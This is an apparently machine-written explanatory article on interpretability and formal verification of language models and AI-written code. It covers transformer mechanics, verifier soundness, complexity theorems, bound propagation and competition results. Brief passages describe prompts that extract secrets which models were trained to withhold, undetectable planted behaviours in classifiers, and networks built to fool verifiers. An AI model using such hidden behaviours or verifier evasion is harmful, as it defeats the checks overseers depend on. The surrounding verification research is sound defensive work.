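# Inspecting and Formally Verifying Neural Language Models, and Trusting the Code They Write

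## What it means to inspect, verify and trust a language model

A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. It assigns probabilities to the next token and writes by sampling from them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, which take a task in plain English and return changes to a program. Two fields help people judge whether to trust such a model or the code it writes. Interpretability studies what a network's internal numbers represent and how they produce its behaviour. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a stated property on every input the property covers. Both fields start from the fact that a language model is a fully known mathematical function, but nobody can read its billions of numbers as a program.

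### From tokens to text

A program called the tokenizer splits the input text into tokens from the model's fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all language models use the transformer, a design that alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which transform each token's vector separately.

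An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and converts the results into positive shares that sum to one. The output is the average of these tokens' values, weighted by those shares. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through the three-token context "refund order please", in which the final token takes 44.0% of its new content from "order", 30.9% from "refund" and 25.1% from itself. The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

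The numbers in all these matrices are the model's weights, and they stay the same for every input once training ends. The vectors the network computes as it processes a prompt are its activations, which change from prompt to prompt.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the vector at the final token with a learned vector for each entry in the vocabulary. This gives every candidate next token a raw score, z. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

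p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting outside the network. With four candidate tokens scoring 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, Hydari and Iqbal get probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 at temperature 1. The top probability rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2. The software around the network then picks a token, either the most likely one ("greedy decoding") or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the end of the text and runs the network again.

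### Why readable numbers do not make a readable program

Anyone who holds the weights can check every step of this process. In *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, Phuong and Hutter (2022) fit a complete GPT-type transformer, including its training and text generation, into fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. The same pseudocode would describe a model that writes working software and one with random weights that writes gibberish. The two models differ only in their weights, which no person wrote. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

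Even a tiny network can be hard to understand when all its weights are visible. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two networks of identical shape, each with two inputs, three intermediate units and one output. The first network's weights are all 1, −1 or 0, and a few lines of algebra show that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, both close to the maximum, but it returns 0.07 for −3 and −2, where the maximum is −2.

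A language model poses the same problem with billions of weights. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program, which an engineer must reverse-engineer because its machine instructions lack the names and comments of the original source code. The comparison may understate the difficulty, because a network never had source code.

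Individual neurons make poor "variables" because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that they take to stand for one concept each. They also cannot assume that the network solves a problem the way a person would. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only afterwards.

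### Three questions about one coding request

Suppose a user asks a model for a Python function that sorts a list of whole numbers in ascending order. The model writes a function whose body is `return sorted(set(xs))`. Given [3, 1, 2], the function returns [1, 2, 3]. Given [2, 1, 2], it returns [1, 2], because converting the list to a set removes duplicates.

An interpretability researcher would want to know what the network computed when it produced that line. She might trace the high probability of the token "set" to a feature that is active on text about removing duplicates. Even if she is right, she can't conclude that the function is wrong unless she also knows that sorting must keep duplicates.

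Formal verification of the model has a different goal, which *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states as proving that, for every input w in a set D, the property R holds of the model's output M(w). Here D might be a thousand wordings of the sorting request, and R might be "the output is valid Python and deletes no files". Such a proof would guarantee R for every wording in D, but the sorting function would still lose duplicates, because R does not mention them.

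The correctness of this function is a third matter and does not involve the network. If the user changes the line to `return sorted(xs)` and proves that the function sorts every list, the proof holds even if the developers trained the model to insert faults. The proof gives no assurance about the next function the model writes, even in answer to the same request.

In principle, one proof could verify both the model and the programs it writes. If R were "the output is a correct sorting function", a proof for all of D would show that every function the model returned to those prompts was correct. But the prover would have to reason about the network and also prove that each program the model might write is correct.

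### Specifications, and what a verifier's answer is worth

The sorting example also shows how much depends on the specification, the precise statement of what a system must do. Bollig's specification for sorting requires the output to be in ascending order and to be a rearrangement of the input. The faulty function meets the first requirement, as does a function that always returns an empty list, but both fail the second.

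Unlike sorting, most of what people want from a neural network is hard to specify. Bollig observes that someone who could write down exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need a network to recognise dogs. Researchers therefore tend to verify narrower properties that they can state exactly. The usual one is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Others are fairness, which requires, for example, that a loan decision does not depend on gender, and equivalence, which requires that a smaller network gives the same answers as the larger one it replaces.

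A verifier is an algorithm that takes a system and a specification and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the system meets the specification whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if the verifier returns "true" whenever the system meets the specification. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. A search for counterexamples that returns "true" when it finds none is also complete but not sound, because it may have missed one. Soundness matters more for trust, because an unsound verifier can approve a system that violates its specification, while an incomplete one wastes effort by failing to approve some systems that meet theirs.

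Testing takes far less work than a sound proof but gives weaker evidence, because each test checks one input while a proof covers every input in the specification, including rare and hostile ones. The second of Bollig's toy networks, for example, would pass a loose test for the maximum on any number of positive inputs. Drawing test inputs at random from a stated distribution makes it possible to estimate the failure rate. If 1,000 independent draws produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to inputs from the same distribution, so it doesn't hold against an attacker who deliberately picks the worst input.

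### Sampling and repeatability

A language model can answer the same request with different programs, but its weights and the prompt determine the probability of every possible response. These probabilities are a function of the weights and prompt, and we can prove properties of it as we can for any other function.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by building a tree of possible responses to one prompt. At each step, the algorithm takes the most probable unresolved response. If that response is unfinished, one run of the network gives the exact probability of each possible next token. If it is complete, a fixed check passes or fails it. Suppose responses with a total probability of 0.70 have passed and responses totaling 0.05 have failed. The true probability of passing then lies between 0.70 and 0.95, whatever the remaining responses contain. The bounds are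 sound after every step and tighten as the search continues. On models with 4 to 70 billion weights, the method certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based verifier with the same budget.

Wadhwa and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only one prompt at a time and is relative to the chosen check. One of their tasks is insecure code, and a program can pass an automated security check and still be insecure. They extend the result to a distribution of prompts by sampling from it, which again gives a statistical estimate with a confidence level.

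The random draw is also controllable. Software makes it with a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed procedure that computes a stream of numbers from a starting value called the seed. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, the model writes the same text, provided the arithmetic is also the same.

On ordinary servers that last condition often fails. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested this by sending one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large model 1,000 times at temperature 0, where no random draw takes place. The model produced 80 different texts. All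 of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 of the 1,000 responses placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Making the order of additions independent of batch size made all 1,000 responses identical.

This kind of repeatability makes models run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, and extended the guarantee to random sampling with a fixed seed. Repeatability also depends on the hardware. In *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of graphics processor matched bit for bit, but a different type shifted the raw scores by around 0.0000001. Replaying an output exactly therefore requires recording much more than the seed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) includes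 the software versions, the hardware and the other requests in the batch among the things to record, and even a full record does not guarantee a match.

Rounding matters for proofs as well as for replays. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers analyze an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds, in an order that depends on the machine. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their answers in response, and these networks misled every verifier they tried. A proof about the ideal network therefore applies to the deployed one only if it also accounts for the machine's arithmetic.

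Cryptographers use "verify" in yet another sense. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs that an output came from a particular set of weights. Such a proof shows which model produced a program, but not whether the program works.

### Where opinions divide

Researchers disagree about how well large models can be understood. The most ambitious hope to reverse-engineer a network completely. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this aim as a full specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Others would accept partial tools that are useful for tasks such as monitoring a model for signs of dangerous behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding allows for this, since it includes success at practical goals as well as the ability to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

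Sceptics think large models are too opaque, or too large, for guarantees. Wadhwa and colleagues argue the opposite but acknowledge that this is the general view of sound verification, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length. A fourth position is to leave the model unexplained and prove that the programs it writes are correct, since a proof about a program holds no matter what wrote it.

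## Theorems on what can be proved or detected

Verifying a model means deciding whether the property R holds of the model's output M(w) for every input w in the set D. Theorists have classified how hard this problem is for different kinds of network, and how hard it is to find the part of a network that produces a given behaviour. Their results depend heavily on the precision of the network's arithmetic and on how long its input texts may be.

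### Checking every input

Running a model on every possible input is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^10 = 10^50 possible inputs of ten tokens. A machine that tested a billion of them per second would need 10^41 seconds, more than 10^23 times the age of the universe. Most coding requests are much longer than ten tokens.

Agarwal and colleagues note that any sound verifier that can only run the model and read its answers needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the size of D, however it chooses its test inputs. Suppose the verifier has tested all inputs but one and found no violation of R. Another model could give the same answers on every tested input and violate R on the last, and the verifier could not tell the two apart.

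Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how often partial checks miss leaks, using a set of prompts small enough to search completely. They trained two open language models to memorise made-up 16-character secrets and to refuse to reveal them. For each of 48 pairs of a secret and a model version, they tried all 4,096 prompts that a fixed template could produce. In 30 pairs, at least one prompt extracted the secret. An auditor who tried 256 of the prompts at random would miss every leak in about 41% of those 30 pairs. If only one prompt extracts the secret, the auditor has to try 3,892 prompts for a 95% chance of finding it. Even the results of the complete search depended on how the models were run, since processing prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time changed the verdict for one of the 48 pairs.

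A verifier that reads the weights can do better, because it can reason about many inputs at once. How much better depends on the kind of network.

### Where Rice's theorem applies

Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts every list correctly. The theorem is about programs with unlimited memory and running time, so it does not rule out verification when both are bounded.

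A language model with fixed precision and a fixed context window (the maximum number of tokens it can read) has finitely many possible inputs and computes each next token in a known number of steps. If we can check a property on each output, then whether it always holds is decidable, because we could in principle try every input. That would never finish in practice, so the important question is how much time a better algorithm needs.

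Rice's theorem does apply to an agent that runs in a loop with no step limit and can read and write unlimited external memory, because such an agent can carry out any computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is a finite table of rules that reads and writes an endless tape, and a finite network can implement the table. The theorem also applies to a model that may write unlimited intermediate text before it answers. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) proves that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can then simulate counter machines, simple computers as powerful as Turing machines. Capping the steps and the memory makes either system finite, but the number of possible runs may be far larger than 10^50.

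### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

A decidable problem can still take too long to solve. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. An efficient algorithm for any one of them would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

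*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, x). The problem is to decide whether some input within given limits produces an output within given limits. A verifier looking for a counterexample has to solve this problem, where the output limits describe the violation.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose we want to know whether some choice of true and false satisfies the formula (a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c). This is a small case of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem whose formulas join many such three-part clauses with "and". The network has one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not a" as 1 − a. For a clause with parts q1, q2 and q3, it computes

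y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

A clause's value is 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. The network outputs the sum of these values over all clauses. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, both clauses give 1 and the output is 2, so this choice satisfies the formula. With a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the second clause gives 0 and the output is 1. The network can output 2 exactly when the formula has a solution. Since the same construction works for any 3-SAT formula, an efficient algorithm for checking whether a ReLU network can produce a given output would also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

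This argument needs inputs of exactly 0 or 1, but a network's inputs can lie in between. If every input is 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause gives 1, even when the formula has no solution. To exclude values in between, Katz and colleagues computed max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each input x, with a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. But x = 0.5 still passes, because it gives 0. Requiring the result to equal ε leaves only x = 0 and x = 1.

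In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange repaired this part of the proof and a second gap, so the theorem stands. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units. Each unit either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once we fix which units output zero, the network is linear and standard methods solve the problem efficiently, but n units have up to 2^n such patterns.

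A verifier that approves a network must prove that no violating input exists, which is a co-NP-complete problem. Given a counterexample, one can quickly confirm that a network is unsafe, but no known type of short proof would confirm safety for every safe network.

### Does any input make a transformer answer yes?

Transformers add attention and inputs of varying length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that read a text and answer yes or no, and asked whether any text makes a given network answer yes. Many verification tasks take this form. For example, to check that a network answers yes only when every key in the text has a value after it, we ask whether it answers yes to any text containing a key without one.

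Whether a transformer accepts at least one text is undecidable if texts can have any length, the arithmetic is exact and the network uses "hardmax" attention, which gives equal shares to the highest-scoring tokens and nothing to the rest. The proof uses puzzles in which a triangle of some size must be filled with tiles of given types, under rules about which tiles may be neighbours. No algorithm can decide for every set of tile types whether a solution exists. For each puzzle, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange construct a four-layer transformer that reads a text as a list of tiles. It computes each tile's row and column from its position in the text, uses attention to fetch the neighbouring tiles, and accepts only a correct solution. The transformer therefore accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The result still holds if the arithmetic uses a limited number of bits that grows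 only with the logarithm of the text's length.

Their proof did not cover softmax attention, which real models use. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that does, using a network with only two attention layers and no information about token order. Such a network can test polynomial equations on token counts. For example, it can accept exactly those texts in which the number of a's (x) and the number of b's (y) satisfy x² − 2y² = 1. It accepts "aaabb", because 9 − 8 = 1. Deciding whether such a network accepts at least one text means deciding whether its equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for all polynomial equations.

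Neither result applies directly to deployed models, which have fixed precision and limited context. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange found that under fixed precision the problem is decidable for both kinds of attention. A network with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so we can cut stretches from any very long accepted text and the network will still accept it. This means it is enough to search texts up to a length exponential in the size of the network. But the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose certificates take exponential time to check, so it provably has no efficient algorithm. Limiting the length of the text also makes the problem decidable. It is then NP-complete if we measure running time against the limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if we measure it against the number of digits needed to write the limit down.

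The shortest text that a small network accepts can be very long. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied networks with "unique hard attention", in which each token takes information from just one other token. A small network of this type can check that a text counts upwards in binary (0000, 0001, 0010 and so on). They extended this idea to build networks whose size grows only polynomially with a number n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which is more than 10^19 for n = 6. Deciding whether such a network accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Deciding whether two such networks always agree is equally hard, so it is very difficult in general to prove that a compressed network of this type behaves like the original.

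Feng and Stiller studied how hard it is to certify that no prompt within a length limit makes a network leak a secret. The problem is co-NP-complete for transformers with just two attention layers that cover the whole prompt, even with one attention head (a single query-key-value calculation) per layer. An efficient algorithm exists if the earlier layers cover only short windows of text and one head at the end covers the whole prompt. The final score then combines separate contributions from small stretches of text, so the algorithm can find the worst prompt piece by piece. This method fails with two layers that cover the whole prompt, because each contribution can depend on all of the text.

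Sampling makes verification even harder, because each token a language model draws affects the probabilities of later ones. To certify that no prompt causes a leak with probability above one half, a verifier has to consider all the random draws for every prompt. Feng and Stiller proved this problem complete for a class that theorists believe to be much harder than co-NP. Even for a single prompt, deciding whether the probability exceeds a threshold is hard in the worst case, so BEAVER may take a very long time to close the gap between its bounds.

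| Source | Attention | Precision | Text length | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange | Hardmax | Exact, or growing with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange | Hardmax | Fixed | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange | Hardmax | Exact | Limited | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how the limit is written |
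| Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues | Softmax, two layers | Exact, or growing with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues | One token at a time | Exact or fixed | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Feng and Stiller | Two global layers | Growing with the logarithm of the problem size | Limited | co-NP-complete |
| Feng and Stiller | Short windows, then one global head | Exact | Limited | Polynomial time |

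### Transformers and formal languages

Other results are positive. A formal language is a set of strings, and any network that answers yes or no defines one, namely the set of strings it accepts. If the languages that a type of transformer can define match a known class, researchers learn what that type can compute and can reuse verification methods developed for the class.

The best-known match is between one version of unique hard attention and the star-free languages. As Agarwal and colleagues recount, Angluin and colleagues proved that this version recognises exactly those languages. In it, each token takes information from the earlier token with the highest score, or from the nearest one if several tie. The star-free languages are those we can describe by joining, combining and excluding sets of strings, without an operator for "repeat any number of times". For example, "some a's followed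 by some b's" is star-free, but "an even number of a's" is not.

Star-free languages are also exactly those that linear temporal logic can describe. Engineers use this logic to specify how hardware and software should behave over time. For example, three conditions define the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on: the last letter is b, an a comes directly before every b, and a b comes directly before every a except the first. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed how to translate any transformer with unique hard attention into such a formula, which existing algorithms can check. The formula may be exponentially larger than the network, which is why verification still takes so much computation.

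Limiting the length of the input changes which languages a network can recognise. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) constructs, for any finite automaton and every r, a hardmax transformer with r + 2 layers that gives the same answers as the automaton on all strings of up to 2^r − 1 symbols. For example, twelve layers are enough to test whether a string of up to 1,023 symbols has an even number of a's, although the language of such strings without the length limit is not star-free.

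Real models use softmax, which gives every token a positive share of attention, whereas these idealised models use unique hard attention, which selects one token and ignores the rest. With exact arithmetic, a softmax network can count by averaging over all tokens. It can then check whether a string has more a's than b's, although the set of such strings is not a star-free language. With fixed precision, rounding eventually makes such counts wrong, and the limits on what unique hard attention can recognise also hold for softmax models. The hardness result does not automatically carry over, because a softmax network that does the same job might have to be much larger. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave that question open. Real models also return probabilities instead of yes or no, and training may never find the weights that a theorist can write down by hand.

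C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, comes closer to what transformers learn in practice. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, give a four-line C-RASP program that recognises correctly nested brackets. It counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position, records a violation wherever the closing ones outnumber the opening ones, and accepts if there are no violations and the final counts are equal. C-RASP can also express "more a's than b's", which transformers learn easily, but not "an even number of a's", which they learn poorly.

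### Finding circuits and planted behaviours

Interpretability researchers search instead for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed this search in multi-layer perceptrons, which are feed-forward networks like those inside a transformer. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are removed.

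Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete even for a single input. A circuit that works for all inputs is harder to find, because checking a proposed circuit means comparing it with the full network on every possible input. This version is complete for Σp2, a class that theorists believe to be harder than NP. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, efficient algorithms cannot even guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. The search remains hard when restricted to shallow networks.

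Efficient algorithms can achieve some weaker goals, such as finding neurons that are active on one list of inputs and inactive on another. They can also find a "quasi-minimal" circuit for one input, meaning a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal changes the output. One way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, and then put the last one back. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

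Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. A popular method goes through a network's components one by one and removes those that have little effect. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. A circuit it finds may match the network on the test inputs and fail on others. Newer methods are faster but still do not guarantee a small circuit that works on every input. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of components it considers. Even a perfect search might return several different circuits that explain the same behaviour.

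According to Feng and Stiller, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, a classifier can contain a planted behaviour that no efficient inspection can detect.

### From worst cases to one trained model

Hardness theorems are about algorithms that must give the right answer for every network in a family, so they do not show that any particular network is hard to verify. A trained model either has a given property or does not, and there may be a short proof of which is true. The hard cases in these proofs are networks that encode logic formulas, tiling puzzles or equations, and a network trained on text may look nothing like them.

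Verifying small systems can be much easier in practice than the worst case suggests. Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Their algorithm ruled out most of the 2^300 possible activation patterns without examining them one by one. Whether a C-RASP program accepts any string is undecidable in general, yet Jiang and colleagues' tool constructed and verified a program in at most 300 seconds per benchmark. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange point out that undecidability rules out only automatic methods that are both sound and complete, so a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" is still possible.

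The theorems rule out a verifier that handles every model quickly and always gives a correct yes or no, unless widely held beliefs about complexity are wrong. Feng and Stiller go further and conclude that, unless NP equals co-NP, no proof format can provide a short, quickly checkable proof of safety for every model that never leaks. Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe, and developers cannot assume that a safe model will have a manageable proof of its safety, especially if someone designed the model to resist analysis. Trained networks might have structure that makes them easier to understand than the worst case, but Adolfi and colleagues judge that the evidence so far is against this for circuits.

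Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the system around the model. Feng and Stiller give the example of a trusted filter that checks each output and replaces any leak it recognises with a fixed safe reply. The guarantee then depends only on the filter, however complicated the network is. It doesn't cover leaks the filter fails to recognise.

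## Algorithms that prove properties of trained networks

The hardness theorems do not rule out a verifier that is sound but sometimes returns "unknown". Most practical tools start from such a verifier, and their core method is bound propagation. The user specifies the allowed inputs, and the verifier computes, for each layer in turn, a set guaranteed to contain every value the layer can produce from them. If every output in the final set satisfies the property, the property holds for every allowed input.

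### Three bounds for one small network

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and the output

y = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2)

We want to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

Interval bound propagation records only the lowest and highest possible value of each number. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2 and y is at most 4. That is true but too weak. The two sums cannot both reach 2, because one needs x2 = 1 and the other needs x2 = −1, and intervals keep no record that the sums share an input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the general rule for a layer that computes Wx + b:

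upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Here u and l are the highest and lowest values of the layer's inputs, and W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. Swapping u and l gives the lower bound.

Linear relaxation encloses each ReLU between straight lines. If the ReLU's input z ranges from l (below 0) to u (above 0), the line joining the two ends of the curve lies on or above it:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

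With l = −2 and u = 2, the right-hand side is z/2 + 1. Adding the bounds for both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel because the verifier keeps formulas in terms of the original inputs, not just ranges. The bound is better than 4 but still above 2.5. In deeper networks the lower bounds matter too, because a negative weight turns a lower bound in one layer into an upper bound in the next. Any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for a ReLU, and good verifiers tune λ separately for each unit.

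Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. Suppose the verifier first splits on the sign of x1 + x2. Where this sum is zero or negative, its ReLU outputs 0, and the relaxed bound on the other ReLU gives y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so this case needs no further splitting. Where the sum is positive, its ReLU outputs exactly x1 + x2, but the relaxed bound on y is still 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 − x2 is positive, then y = 2·x1 ≤ 2. Otherwise y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2. Every case stays below 2.5, which proves the property. The network reaches 2 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, so 2 is the true maximum.

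With enough splits, this method settles any property of this kind for a ReLU network. The problem is NP-complete, and each split unit can double the number of cases, so the method depends on bounds tight enough to settle most cases early. Modern tools compute bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

### What attention adds

A feed-forward layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies uncertain values by each other. The attention score depends on the product of the query and the key, which both vary with the input. If both equal a number x between −1 and 1, their product x² lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as unrelated and returns −1 to 1. Splitting the range helps less than it does with ReLU, which is exactly linear once the sign of its input is fixed, because a product stays nonlinear however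 finely we divide its range.

Softmax then turns uncertain scores into uncertain shares. If two tokens each have a score of 0 that may be off by up to 1, either token's share can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. The layer multiplies these shares by values that are also uncertain.

A verifier that bounds each share separately also drops the constraint that the shares sum to one. Suppose three tokens receive shares of 0.5 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.3. The separate ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5, but the sum rules this out, because the third token takes at least 0.1, which would leave at most 0.4 for the second. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep this constraint throughout the calculation and prove that doing so certifies cases that separate ranges cannot.

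Errors compound with depth because each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced linear relaxation with intervals in parts of three classifiers of handwritten digits. The bounds changed by no more than rounding error for the two-layer network, by up to 5.6 for the four-layer network, and by up to nearly 800 for the six-layer network.

Richer descriptions of the possible values slow this growth but require more computation. A zonotope describes a set as a centre point plus a list of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Values that depend on the same input share a factor, so their errors can cancel. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) note in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* that zonotopes require little computation but are too imprecise for softmax, and that existing methods for a more expressive version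 take exponential time.

Shi and colleagues published the first verification algorithm for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), which extended linear relaxation to attention. They applied it to small classifiers that label sentences as positive or negative. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), Bonaert and colleagues used zonotopes to prove that some classifications stay the same when any words are replaced by listed synonyms. Researchers are still looking for tighter bounds, as in *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), which deals with softmax, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

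### The networks that verifiers can handle

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the best picture of what verifiers can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools competed on 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scores by proving the property or by producing an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a GPU.

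Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Two researchers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The organisers' list of incorrect results has one entry for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the established tool NeuralSAT and none for Vibecheck. That is a good record for AI-written code, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they catch a false claim of proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. One set of 100 problems helps with this by encoding 3-SAT formulas whose answers are known in advance. A longer-term goal is to make every verifier output a proof that a separate program can check.

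The networks in Ladner and colleagues' report range widely in size:

| Network | Weights | Inputs that vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | About 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box gets the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable turn advice in stated situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny pixel changes do not alter the class |
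| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Tiny pixel changes do not alter the class |
| Image generators joined to a checking network | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | The car in the image is about as far away as requested |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not alter the class |

The number of weights doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights, and their designers limited them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. These models sort small photographs into ten categories with about 60% accuracy, and the property allows each pixel value to change by at most 1/255, a single brightness step.

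Training a network to be easier to verify lowers its accuracy, and many of its answers still cannot be certified. One such classifier in the 2026 competition labels 57.2% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 35.5% as both correct and stable when every pixel value may change by up to 8/255. Across six such classifiers and 60,000 image checks, the tool ran out of time on 2,994, despite a limit of almost 17 minutes per check.

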